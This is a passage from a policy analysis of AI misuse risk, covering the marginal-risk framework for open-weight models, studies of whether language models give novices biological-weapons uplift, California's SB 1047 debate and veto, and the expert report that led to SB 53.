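6. State the assumptions and the uncertainty.

Kapoor and colleagues then examined earlier research on several kinds of misuse, including biological weapons and cyberattacks, and found it insufficient to characterise the marginal risk of open models. Much of the disagreement arose because researchers had studied different steps under different assumptions. Harris and Zuckerberg had talked past each other in a similar way.

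"Insufficient" leaves open whether the added risk is large or small. In practice, though, the framework favours opponents of restrictions, because anyone who wants to restrict open weights has to produce evidence at step four, and that evidence won't exist if nobody has done the experiments.

### The federal report on open weights

Biden's executive order had asked the Commerce Department for a report on open models. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) published it on 30 July 2024. The NTIA organised the report around marginal risk, counting a risk from open models only if it exceeded the risk from closed models, from other technology such as search engines, and from open models already in circulation.

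The first two comparisons closely match an earlier policy brief led by Bommasani, which *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* quotes as measuring risk "relative to (a) closed models or (b) pre-existing technologies". But regulators routinely compare a new product with what already exists, and NTIA reports that commenters generally agreed with the approach, so it could have come from several of them. The academics probably helped make marginal risk the standard way to frame the question. That would be conceptual use in Carol Weiss's sense, since it shaped what officials looked for more than what they found.

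On biological and other mass-casualty weapons, NTIA wrote that "No current models, proprietary or widely available, offer uplift" over information on the internet. The evidence supported only the weaker claim that nobody had shown a clear uplift. RAND had found no difference in a test with 12 teams, and OpenAI had measured a small improvement that could have been due to chance. A legislator who read only NTIA's report would not have known how little testing there had been.

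The NTIA concluded that the government should not restrict open weights "at this time", but should collect and evaluate evidence and keep the capacity to act quickly if a specific danger appeared. Its fact sheet (NTIA, 2024) presents this as support for making powerful models widely available, with benefits for small companies and researchers. The United States had no such restriction, so the recommendation left the law unchanged, but in practice it gave opponents of new limits an official document to cite.

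NTIA was more candid about a weakness in its plan. Researchers mostly study models that are already public, so the evidence that would justify a restriction might emerge only after a model's release, when nobody can take the weights back. NTIA proposed watching the leading closed models for early signs of risk, assuming that open models would match them within months or years.

### Models overtake the virologists

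In 2025, researchers tested models on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about troubleshooting laboratory work. For each question, a model has to pick every correct statement from a list of four to ten and gets no credit for a partly right answer. Guessing succeeds about one time in 16 with four statements and almost never with ten. For comparison, expert virologists had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any source except AI or a colleague. The best model outscored 94% of them, even on questions within their own specialities, according to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026).

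AI models now commonly outscore human experts on tests like these. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) reports that the model Beam scored 52% on the virology test, compared with 21.1% for human experts, which tied it for third among 13 models. On a related test about human pathogens, all 13 models scored between 48.3% and 61%, above the experts' 31%.

AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps and use software along the way, also do well. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, June 2026) set agents three tasks that call for both biology and programming, and every agent beat the median expert on all three. In three follow-up experiments, a laboratory robot successfully carried out procedures that an OpenAI model had written for it. A would-be attacker with access to such a robot could use it for some of the handwork, so a novice's clumsiness may be less of a safeguard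 than some people assume.

In 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3, a stricter tier of safeguards in its own policy, without waiting for laboratory proof. According to Zhang and colleagues, one reason was an internal trial in which the model noticeably helped novices plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) list the improvement as 2.53-fold in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*. Trials like this were tiny, sometimes with eight to ten people, so Anthropic was treating an uncertain warning as sufficient reason to act, consistent with OpenAI's remark about false negatives. OpenAI has since promised, in *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age*, to advance safeguards alongside capability, and NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) reports that some companies are limiting how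 quickly the public gets agents that can use biological AI tools.

Good answers from a model do not always lead to better plans. Gupta and colleagues, most of whom worked at Amazon, had non-experts draft attack plans with and without a model, and specialists graded the plans without knowing which ones had been written with it. Some plans written with the model earned ratings equivalent to expert instruction. But the researchers could confirm a material improvement only for radiological weapons, not for biological, chemical or nuclear ones.

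### Novices at a screen and at a bench

Two studies from February 2026 come closest to testing the claim lawmakers hear, and they seem to conflict. Zhang and colleagues gave novices difficult biology tasks to do on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with access to several models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The novices with models also beat experts on three of the four tests that had an expert score. Nearly 90% of them reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

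The ratio is based on a small sample. Ten participants from fields such as English and philosophy did all the written tasks, switching between working with and without a model, and another 47 with technical backgrounds did the programming tasks. Models working alone often scored higher than the novices using them. The novices ignored good answers or asked poor questions, so more practised users might have gained more.

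The other study, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), recruited 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, for eight weeks of four-hour sessions in a real laboratory. The participants worked without instruction on five tasks that together represented the process of producing a virus, using harmless materials. Half could use only the internet, while the rest could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. The staff who judged the results did not know which tools each participant had used. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, helped fund the study and advised on its design but had no authority over the design.

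Only four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) and five of the 76 without (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. People with models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks and got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

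*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), which reviewed the two studies in September, suggested that models may help far more with digital analysis than with physical work. That is plausible, but the laboratory trial was also much less likely than the other study to detect a benefit if there was one.

### A doubling that a trial could miss

Suppose a hypothetical trial of the same size has 76 people in the internet group and 77 in the model group. To succeed, each person has to find a workable plan and then carry it out in the laboratory. With only the internet, 40% find a workable plan. The model is excellent at planning, so 80% of its users find one. It doesn't help with the laboratory work, which one in six people with a workable plan completes in either group.

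In the internet group, the chance of success is 40% × 1/6, or about 6.7%. In the model group, it is 80% × 1/6, or about 13.3%. The model doubles a novice's chances, and in a typical run of the trial, 5 people succeed without it and 10 succeed with it.

The one-sided Fisher's exact test that Hong and colleagues used gives a p-value of about 0.14 for those counts. The usual cut-off is 0.05, so the researchers would report no significant difference for a model that had doubled the success rate. With 5 successes in the internet group, the model group would need 13 for the difference to be significant. A trial would need roughly 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this doubling.

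The imaginary model would also do very well on a written test of planning, yet about 87% of its users would fail. A benchmark measures the 80% chance of getting the plan right but not the one-in-six chance of completing the handwork. Estimating how likely a novice is to succeed requires both numbers. If better coaching or a robot made the handwork easier, the same benchmark score would imply many more successes.

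The real trial had this problem. Its designers had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them, but the tasks turned out to be much harder. They calculate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The confidence interval for the core tasks is wide enough to include models cutting the success rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by 2.6.

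### Bad hands or bad advice?

People soon interpreted the laboratory trial in two ways. Some thought it confirmed the importance of tacit knowledge, the practical know-how gained from laboratory work. Others thought the models of mid-2025 were not good enough. The difference matters for policy because the need for practical know-how might keep protecting the public for years, whereas better models come out every few months.

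In November 2026, researchers at RAND and SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on preventing pandemics, went back to the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) looked at a planning step that participants could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis had counted 56 people with models as passing it, but the notebooks showed that only 29 had a workable approach going into their last laboratory attempt. Twelve of those 29 succeeded, or 41%; dividing by 56 instead would give 21%. The models had often given wrong advice, and 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes.

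Sixty people had got as far as requesting materials. If all of them had started with a workable approach and succeeded at the same 41% rate, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, since the people who planned correctly may also have been more capable in the laboratory. Even so, Rodriguez and colleagues give a good reason not to treat the 2025 trial as a measurement of 2026 models. A separate SecureBio article, *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026), goes further and argues that the simplest routes to misuse need only basic laboratory skills. Jia, Bostock and Mak draw on their own laboratory experience, which is weaker evidence than a trial.

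People with training may be the more immediate concern. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, its report on testing the model, describes a planning trial with PhD-level biologists. They scored 0.64 out of 1 on average with a model and 0.37 with only the internet, a statistically significant difference, although even the best plans were not fully viable. In September 2026, Anthropic said that it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026). The five cases show that worrying requests come from people who already have laboratory skills, but not that any of these scientists was building a weapon or that Claude gave them something they could not have found elsewhere.

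### What each side can make of it

A supporter of binding rules can argue, without showing that a chatbot can turn a novice into a weapon-maker, that the harm would be enormous and that trials of affordable size will miss a real doubling of risk more often than not. The results also go out of date quickly. Hong and colleagues finished their experiment in August 2025 and published in February 2026, by which time developers had newer models on sale. A government that waits for a significant result may get it after the dangerous model is public. Gounder (2026) also points out in *Anthropic report* that the present safeguards are voluntary. Anthropic blocked those five users without any law requiring it to.

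An opponent can answer that "we might have missed it" would justify restricting almost anything. In the laboratory trial, about 95% of novices failed even though they had the best models of the time without safety filters, a fully equipped laboratory and the necessary materials. A real attacker would also have to find the laboratory and materials and avoid the police. Based on the pooled estimate, an improvement of more than 2.6-fold is unlikely, at least for those models. Biological attacks have also been rare and mostly ineffective. Mouton and colleagues count 36 among 209,706 terrorist attacks over 50 years, or about 0.017% (their report misprints this as 0.0001%), with a median death toll of zero. If the main obstacles are physical, controls on materials and equipment might do more good than rules on models, with less harm to research.

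Nobody has shown a novice getting close to a weapon, as the opponent says, but the supporter is right that the experiments could not have ruled out a serious increase in risk. Their underlying disagreement is over who should bear the burden of proof. More trials will narrow the range of plausible effects, but they cannot settle how small a chance of mass death should trigger a law. The evidence favours modest duties, such as testing models and reporting the results, over a ban on release, since testing would reduce the uncertainty that both sides complain about.

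Later results have changed people's arguments more than their conclusions. NTIA's statement that no model offers uplift no longer holds for work done on a computer, so opponents of binding rules now have to rely on the difficulty of laboratory work and the cost of regulation. People who worry about misuse now focus more on whether practical skill is a barrier, because the dispute over what models know is largely over. RAND's work is the clearest example of this shift. In 2024 its researchers concluded that attack planning was beyond the models they tested, and in 2026 RAND staff helped write the analysis suggesting that newer models could give novices more help in the laboratory.

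Marginal risk remains the common test for open models. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), published in November, still recommends it, but notes that most evaluations do not measure models systematically against existing tools. A series of releases could also each pass the test while the total risk kept rising, a flaw that matters more as open models improve. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which tied with Beam at more than twice the experts' score in virology, comes from a Chinese company known for publishing its models' weights. Once a model like that is available to download, each new one adds little by comparison. NTIA recognized this problem in 2024, writing that the existence of one unsafe open model does not make it wise to release another, but its three conditions offer no way to add up the small increases in risk.

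## The Carnegie debate on California's SB 1047

State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill would have made developers take precautions with their largest models, open or closed. California legislators passed it four weeks after NTIA advised against restricting open models for the time being. On 12 September, before Governor Gavin Newsom had decided whether to sign the bill, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, held an online debate about it through its West Coast office, Carnegie California. Newsom vetoed the bill 17 days later.

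### What the bill required

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered a model only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at market prices for computing. Wiener adapted the compute threshold from Biden's executive order, but the cost threshold might have mattered more over time. Computing gets cheaper, so a developer could eventually pass 10^26 operations for less than $100 million and escape the law. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the compute threshold, but it could have adjusted the cost threshold only for inflation.

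A company could also become a developer by fine-tuning someone else's covered model (training it further on new data), if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million. Suppose a laboratory spent $200 million training a model and published the weights. A hospital that adapted the model for $50,000 would have no duties under the bill, while a software firm that spent $15 million and passed the compute threshold would have all of a developer's duties. Read literally, the bill also excluded the hospital's version from the "derivatives" covered by the laboratory's duties, because it counted fine-tuned copies only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. That looks like a drafting mistake, since people on both sides argued as if the laboratory would be responsible for cheap modifications.

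The duties all concerned "critical harm". This included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also included mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or from a model that acted with little human supervision and did what would be a serious crime if a person did it. Other harms of similar gravity also counted.

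The bill excluded harm that came from information an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. This exclusion was a version of marginal risk, and developers could have used Mark Zuckerberg's answer to Tristan Harris, that the instructions were already on the internet, as a legal defence. A court would have had to decide whether a model that gathered scattered facts for a user was only supplying "information" available elsewhere.

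Before training a covered model, a developer had to protect it against theft, make sure it could be shut down completely, and write a safety and security protocol that included a testing procedure. The public would get a redacted copy of the protocol, and the state's attorney general could see the full version. Before releasing the model, the developer had to test whether it could cause or materially enable a critical harm, and could not release it if an unreasonable risk remained. From 2026, an independent auditor would check compliance every year. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws, also lists a requirement to report safety incidents within 72 hours.

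Throughout, the bill required developers to take "reasonable care". The phrase comes from negligence, the part of tort law that lets people sue when somebody's carelessness injures them. It requires a developer to take the precautions a sensible developer would take in the same position, not to make harm impossible.

### Ten rounds of amendment

Wiener told Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, that he published an outline of the bill in September 2023 to get comments from companies, investors, academics and activists. Legislators amended the bill ten times between 20 March and 22 August 2024, according to LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB1047 Compare Versions* (2024).

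Some of the changes made the bill stricter. An analysis for a California State Assembly committee proposed removing an exemption for developers who could show early on that a model was safe, and adding outside audits from 2028. The final text brought the audits forward to 2026. Most of the later changes made the bill milder. *All Eyes on Sacramento* (Kohler, 2024), a primer that Carnegie published the day before its debate, explains that legislators replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", removed criminal penalties for perjury and narrowed the attorney general's power to act before harm occurred. They also dropped plans for a new state division to oversee the law, and gave some of the division's work to an existing agency and a nine-member board.

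Anthropic had asked for several changes, got some of them, and then gave the bill measured support. Others thought the companies had won too much. Eleveld and Jaisimha (2024), in *California SB 1047*, complained that the technology lobby had turned "a watchdog into a lapdog". But From the New World, a website opposed to the bill, argued that legislators had abolished the oversight division "in name only". The division did survive in part, since the agency and the board could still write rules. The change from assurance to care was still a substantial concession, because a developer can take every sensible precaution and be unable to assure anyone that a model is safe.

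### Four speakers and no recording

Carnegie's speakers debated whether SB 1047, as the legislature had passed it, would "do more good than harm". The Carnegie Endowment's event page, *The Future of AI Regulation* (2024), announces an hour-long debate with two speakers in favour and two against, but does not identify who took which side. The page's video no longer plays, and no recording or transcript seems to be publicly available elsewhere.

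Other documents make it fairly clear who spoke on each side. Ion Stoica, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-founded the data company Databricks, was the first person to sign *Open Letter*, which urged Newsom to veto the bill. Lauren Wagner, a researcher and investor who used to work at Meta and Google, was the 27th of its 228 signatories. Dan Hendrycks ran the Center for AI Safety. From the New World's *Need to Know*, quoting the journalist Tim Lee, identifies the center as an official sponsor of the bill. That leaves Ketan Ramakrishnan, who teaches tort law at Yale, as the second speaker in favour. His published work is consistent with supporting the bill, although he may have had reservations.

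Of the four speakers, only Ramakrishnan wrote at length on the questions in dispute. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024), published in May, examined what tort law could do before and after governments regulate AI. He returned to the subject two years later in a long law review article. The letter that Stoica and Wagner signed warns, in only a few sentences, that SB 1047 would stifle open-source AI and discourage investment and small businesses, and asks for regulation "grounded in evidence". Supporters made their case more fully in *Open Letter Supporting SB1047 from Academics*, whose signatories included Stuart Russell, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio but neither Hendrycks nor Ramakrishnan. These texts show what each camp was arguing at the time, but the speakers may have said something different at the debate.

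### Who pays for a stranger's crime?

Opponents feared that developers would be held liable for what other people did with their models. Fortune (2024) reported in July that they thought the bill's vague language left developers exposed when customers deployed or modified a model. One signatory of the *Open Letter* compared this to holding carmakers responsible when criminals use cars. Andrew Ng, a Stanford computer scientist and one of the bill's best-known critics, wanted lawmakers to regulate applications of AI instead of the underlying technology. He repeated this position in *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source* after the veto.

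The academics who supported the bill replied that a developer would owe damages only if four things were all true:

1. The model had caused or materially enabled a critical harm.
2. It was above both the cost and the compute thresholds.
3. A search engine, a weak model or other public information could not have been used to do the same harm.
4. The developer had failed to take reasonable care.

They also asked what the "application" would be if a criminal used a general-purpose model directly to do massive damage. The question matters because a rule on applications works best when a law-abiding business sits between the model and the harm. A hospital that uses a model for diagnosis can follow such rules, but a terrorist using the model directly will ignore them.

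The comparison with cars has some support in tort law. Ramakrishnan notes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that courts have not required car dealers to check whether their customers have valid driving licences. He argues that if a model teaches programming so well that a beginner learns enough to steal from a cryptocurrency wallet, it would be a mistake to hold the developer liable simply because the model was useful. But he also calls it indefensible to say that developers should never be liable for misuse. He prefers negligence because it allows a court to consider both the danger and the benefits of a model.

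Some critics wanted the bill to go further. The law professor Gabriel Weil, writing for the Institute for Law & AI, argued for strict liability, under which developers would pay for the harm they caused even if they had been careful. He reasoned that building a model should still be profitable if it creates more value than harm. Ramakrishnan objects that developers collect only part of that value, especially when they give a model away.

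### Weights that nobody can recall

The shutdown requirement alarmed people who build on open models. A developer can switch off a model on its own computers, but not copies that others have downloaded. The AI Alliance's *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047* argued that requiring a shutdown control would severely penalise open-source development. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, thought developers would avoid building on a model that someone else might have to turn off. Legislators addressed much of this concern by limiting the shutdown duty to models "controlled by the developer".

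The remaining question was liability after release. *Coalition Letter on California Bill SB 1047*, on the website of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, conceded that the bill would not ban any existing open model but predicted that open models near the frontier would gradually be phased out. The academics who supported the bill replied that nobody can take back published weights, so a company should think hard before publishing them. They wrote that liability would change a company's decision only if the company itself believed that the risk of catastrophe was too high.

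This last claim is wrong, for the reason Ramakrishnan gave against strict liability. Suppose a developer would gain $1 million from publishing a model's weights and outside users would gain $200 million, but there is a 1% chance that somebody will use the model in a cyberattack that does $500 million of damage. The expected damage is $5 million, so publishing leaves society $196 million better off on average. But a developer who had to pay for the damage whatever precautions it took would expect to lose $4 million, and would keep the weights private even if it thought the release was worthwhile for society.

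A reasonable-care standard helps, since a court that weighed the benefits properly would find the release justified and award nothing. But if the developer expected courts to get such a case wrong half the time, its expected liability would be $2.5 million, still more than it would gain. So opponents had grounds to expect fewer open releases, even with the amended standard. Whether that would be a loss depends on how great the danger is. If the chance of the same attack were 50% instead of 1%, the expected damage would be $250 million, and society would be better off without the release.

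### Care without standards

Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, called the bill's requirements premature because the science of AI safety was underdeveloped. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, another signatory of the letter to Newsom, argued that vague duties could make AI less safe. He thought that companies that had to guess what a court would consider reasonable would copy one another, and that anyone who tried a better method would risk a lawsuit.

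Supporters pointed out that leading developers had already promised at a summit in Seoul to set thresholds for severe risk, and not to deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below them. They argued that the promise was worth little unless the companies could keep it, in which case they could do much of what the bill asked. They also saw the bill's lack of detailed instructions as a strength, since a fixed list of tests would soon have been out of date.

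Chilson's argument applies equally to existing law, since AI developers had a duty of reasonable care under ordinary negligence law before the bill and kept it after the veto. SB 1047 would have added tests, a published protocol, audits and a public official with the power to sue. Ramakrishnan argues in a 2026 article that liability alone can discourage a company from studying its model's dangers, because the research may create evidence for future plaintiffs. He concludes that government or neutral experts need to make sure that developers investigate the risks. This is a better argument for the bill than the threat of damages, though companies would still have had a motive to do the required tests as narrowly as the auditors allowed.

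### Sacramento or Washington

OpenAI argued that the federal government should handle national security risks, such as the spread of biological weapons. Wiener replied that this was no reason to leave the problem to Congress, which was not acting, and cited California's data privacy law as a precedent, according to a copy of his reply on the Longterm Wiki. He also noted that OpenAI had not criticised any specific provision of the bill. Wiener said he would welcome a strong federal law that overrode his own. Anthropic also doubted that Congress would deal with catastrophic risks in time.

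The text that Stoica and Wagner signed does not discuss federal action, though some signatories did so in their own comments. Wiener and Anthropic were right about the timing, at least for that Congress, which passed no such law. But Congress's failure to act does not show that California's bill was good, and companies could reasonably worry about having to follow different rules in several states.

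### The same arguments on other stages

Stoica also faced Wiener on a panel at an industry conference. The panel summary, in The AI Conference's *Ion Stoica*, lists the bill's effects on innovation, business and public safety among the topics. A Lawfare interviewer also pressed Wiener on the charge that he would squash innovation. The Cognitive Revolution's *Final Analysis on CA's AI Bill SB 1047*, a podcast recorded shortly before the final votes, featured Nathan Calvin, Dean Ball and Steve Newman. Its host had wavered over the proposed regulator's powers but said that, after the latest changes, he would sign the bill if he were governor.

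The overlap makes it hard to credit Carnegie with introducing anything new. In June, Ng had objected to regulating the technology, and Li, Lofgren and the companies had all made their main arguments by August. The podcast was the only one of these discussions in which anyone reported a change of mind, and it came too late to affect the bill's text. Experts had a better chance of changing the wording a year earlier, when Wiener was asking for comments.

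### The veto

In his veto message, Newsom said he supported the bill's aims but wanted a different approach. He objected mainly to the bill singling out large models by their computing power, according to the encyclopedia entry *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. He argued that the bill ignored whether a model was used in high-risk settings, and that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also wanted regulation to be based on evidence, and he rejected the idea that California had no role in addressing national security risks from AI.

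Two of Newsom's reasons resemble arguments made against the bill. His point about high-risk settings is close to Ng's preference for regulating applications, and his appeal to evidence resembles the letter that Stoica and Wagner signed. But addressing his complaint about small models would mean extending the law to more companies, including the start-ups that opponents said they were protecting. The opponents got the result they wanted, but partly on grounds that most of them would have disliked as the basis for a new bill.

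Lobbying is more likely than the debate to have influenced the bill. Meta, Microsoft and Google sent lawmakers long letters, and The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) reports that opponents focused on the testing and safety requirements and said little about whistleblower protections. The start-up investors Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz also organised letters. The state Senate's votes suggest that the campaign had some effect. Senators first passed the bill 32 to 1, according to Aaronson's *In Support of SB 1047*. In August they approved the milder final version by only 29 to 9, according to *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office.

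Members of Congress probably mattered for a different reason, which is that opposition from fellow Californian Democrats such as Lofgren and Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, made it easier for Newsom to reject a bill that a Democratic legislature had passed by a wide margin. Lofgren's letter, which the state chamber of commerce publicised (CalChamber, 2024), argued that the bill dealt with hypothetical dangers and neglected demonstrable ones such as discrimination and deepfakes. Newsom also had an economic reason to listen, since 32 of the 50 leading AI companies on a Forbes list were based in California. The bill's supporters cited that figure in *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, 2024) to show how much the state's rules would matter.

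None of this proves that lobbying decided the outcome. Newsom may have believed what he wrote, and the bill's supporters lobbied him hard too. The AI companies also disagreed with one another. Elon Musk's xAI backed the bill and Anthropic came to support it, according to Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*.

On the four questions about influence, the evidence for the debate itself is weak. It took place before Newsom's decision, and Kohler had written a day earlier that the governor had not taken a position, so the debate could still have persuaded him. But the legislature had finished its work two weeks before the debate, so it was too late to amend the bill. Nothing in the veto message matches a distinctive proposal from the speakers, Newsom did not credit the event, and the other explanations are much stronger. Without the recording, though, a specific phrase or argument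 that reached Newsom's staff could have gone unnoticed.

On the day of the veto, Newsom named Carnegie's president, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, as one of the experts who would help develop a new approach. Cuéllar's past service as a justice of the California Supreme Court explains the choice better than Carnegie's hour-long online event does.

### Carnegie's advice for the next bill

The debate may have had more effect on its hosts. In October, Kohler and Klaus (2024) looked back on the bill in *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance*. Ian Klaus, who directed Carnegie California, had taken part in the event. One lesson they drew was that developers already had a duty of reasonable care under tort law, so future debates should focus less on whether to impose liability and more on how to meet that duty. Kohler's primer from the day before the debate had mentioned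 reasonable care without explaining that it was existing law. A tort scholar on the panel could have prompted the change, but so could the academics' letter, which made the same point.

Kohler and Klaus also wanted to keep the bill's "trust but verify" approach, which gives companies room to experiment but requires a minimum of openness and diligence. They thought independent audits deserved more attention, even though critics feared that auditors would be enforcing best practices that did not yet exist. Bailey's *Why the Veto of California Senate Bill 1047 Could Lead to Safer AI Policies* (American Enterprise Institute, 2024) was more sympathetic to the veto but also called for a debate that drew on research and weighed the trade-offs.

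Kohler and Klaus's most useful advice was that opponents of regulation should say how severe, likely and near they thought the harms were, and that supporters should say how far they were prepared to burden or restrict the development of models. But both sides should answer both questions, because the case for a bill depends on all the answers together.

Suppose a law costs $50 million a year and the disaster it is meant to prevent would cost $10 billion. The law pays for itself if it lowers the yearly chance of disaster by at least half a percentage point. An opponent who puts that chance at 0.1% should reject the law even if it would remove the danger entirely. A supporter who puts the chance at 4% and expects the law to cut it by a quarter expects a reduction of one percentage point, which is worth twice the law's cost. If both state their numbers, they can see that they disagree mainly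 about the likelihood of disaster and look for evidence on that. If they speak only of "innovation" and "safety", they may miss this and argue about details such as perjury penalties.

The letters to Newsom did not answer Carnegie's question. Opponents asked for evidence without discussing any, and the academics in favour wrote that researchers had made the case for the risks "at length". Neither letter mentioned the RAND and OpenAI trials on biological weapons, which had been public for more than six months. Hendrycks had put the chance of doom at 80%, according to Lee, but that estimate concerned the fate of humanity and is little help in judging how often a criminal would use a model to attack a power grid. Anthropic came closest to answering part of the question when it estimated that the potential for serious misuse could arrive in one to three years.

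## The California expert report that became SB 53

On 29 September 2024, the day he vetoed SB 1047, Governor Newsom asked three people to help California find another way to regulate frontier models: Fei-Fei Li, co-director of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley. They led what became the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower bill by the same author, Scott Wiener. In the bill's opening findings, the Legislature praises the group's principles.

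### A panel with a deadline

In its December 2024 *Update from the Co-Leads*, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models promised a draft report early the next year and a final version by summer, for the governor and the Legislature to consider. Legislators would therefore have the final version before their session ended in September. Weiss thought research was rarely used directly because so many conditions had to hold, but this panel met several of them. The governor, who had the power to decide, had asked the question and had not yet settled on an answer, and the experts would finish in time.

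Several members had taken part in the fight over SB 1047. Li had criticised the bill, and Ian Klaus, who joined the writing group, had been at Carnegie's debate. The reviewers of the draft included Ion Stoica, who had signed the letter asking for a veto, and Yoshua Bengio, who had signed one supporting the bill. The two lead writers were Rishi Bommasani of Stanford, who had helped develop the marginal-risk approach to open models, and Scott Singer of Carnegie. None of the authors or reviewers listed an AI company as an affiliation, so the industry's main chance to contribute was the public comment period.

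### Sixty comments and a stronger warning

The group published its draft on 18 March 2025 and received more than 60 responses. Academia, industry and civil society each supplied at least a quarter of them. The AI Alliance, in *Feedback on the Draft Report by Joint California Policy Working Group*, and staff at the Institute for Law & AI were among the respondents who made their comments public. *LawAI's Comments on the Draft Report* (Arnold, Bullock and colleagues, 2025) discusses liability and insurance. Its co-authors include Gabriel Weil, who had wanted strict liability in SB 1047. The final report did not take up strict liability. The group summarised the comments without naming anyone, so it is hard to link a revision to a particular critic.

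The final version of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* came out on 17 June. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) list revisions that are mostly additions and changes of emphasis. They strengthened their criticism of thresholds based only on compute, discussed whistleblower protection for people who are not employees, and warned that courts might treat some disclosure duties as compelled speech. They also put more emphasis on defining reportable incidents narrowly at first, so that trivial reports would not hide serious ones.

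The most important addition for SB 53 concerned misuse. Following an international scientific report that Bengio led, Bommasani and colleagues separated harms with established evidence, such as scams, from those with "unclear but growing evidence", including AI-enabled hacking and biological attacks. In June they added that the evidence on weapons had grown since the March draft, relying mainly on AI companies' own documents. OpenAI wrote in April that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. In May, Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that they were needed. Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro passed an early-warning threshold for help with cyberattacks.

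A company's warning about its own product deserves some weight because such warnings invite regulation. But the group recommended that policymakers focus on marginal risk, and most of this evidence concerned capability. For example, the group cited an OpenAI model's score on the virology test but did not discuss the RAND and OpenAI trials, which had tested marginal risk directly.

Because the evidence was weak, the group favoured policies that would produce better evidence. If developers have to publish their safety tests and report accidents, legislators will know more when they consider stricter rules. This is a good argument for disclosure in particular, because disclosure does relatively little harm if the danger turns out to be small.

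### Tobacco, oil and a computer worm

The group also used history as evidence. In 1988 a graduate student released a program meant to count the machines on the internet, and within a day it had compromised 5 to 10% of them. The internet's designers had built it for a small, trusted community, and its weaknesses were hard to remove by the time they were obvious. Tobacco companies privately confirmed that smoking was harmful while paying for public statements that stressed doubt. Bommasani and colleagues concluded that the public needs access to companies' research. Oil companies modelled global warming fairly accurately but told the public that the science was uncertain. The group concluded from this case that outsiders need to check companies' research.

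Some commenters objected that AI companies already publish safety reports and are more cooperative than tobacco companies were. The group agreed that the two industries' motives might differ and said so in the final text. Its choice of cases is a bigger problem. Smoking, global warming and insecure networks all proved harmful, so they show the harm of acting late but not how often early warnings are wrong. The group's shorter examples of pesticide rules, building codes and seat belts are all successes. A fair test of early action would include a feared technology that turned out to be safe, and count what the precautions cost.

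The comparisons still reached the Legislature, but without some of their caveats. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 16 July, repeats the tobacco parallel without the group's warning about motives. Committee staff also wrote that independent audits could have "altered the trajectory of the climate crisis". The group had claimed only that outside assessment could have helped policymakers make better decisions.

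### From the report to the bill

Wiener had introduced SB 53 in January 2025. At first it dealt mainly with whistleblowers and CalCompute, a proposed public computing cluster, both from SB 1047. The Senate passed it 37 to 0 in May. On 8 July, three weeks after the final report, Wiener amended the bill to make developers publish their safety protocols and report serious incidents. He amended it heavily again on 5 September. The table compares the group's advice with the resulting law.

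| Subject | The working group's advice | SB 53 as enacted |
|---|---|---|
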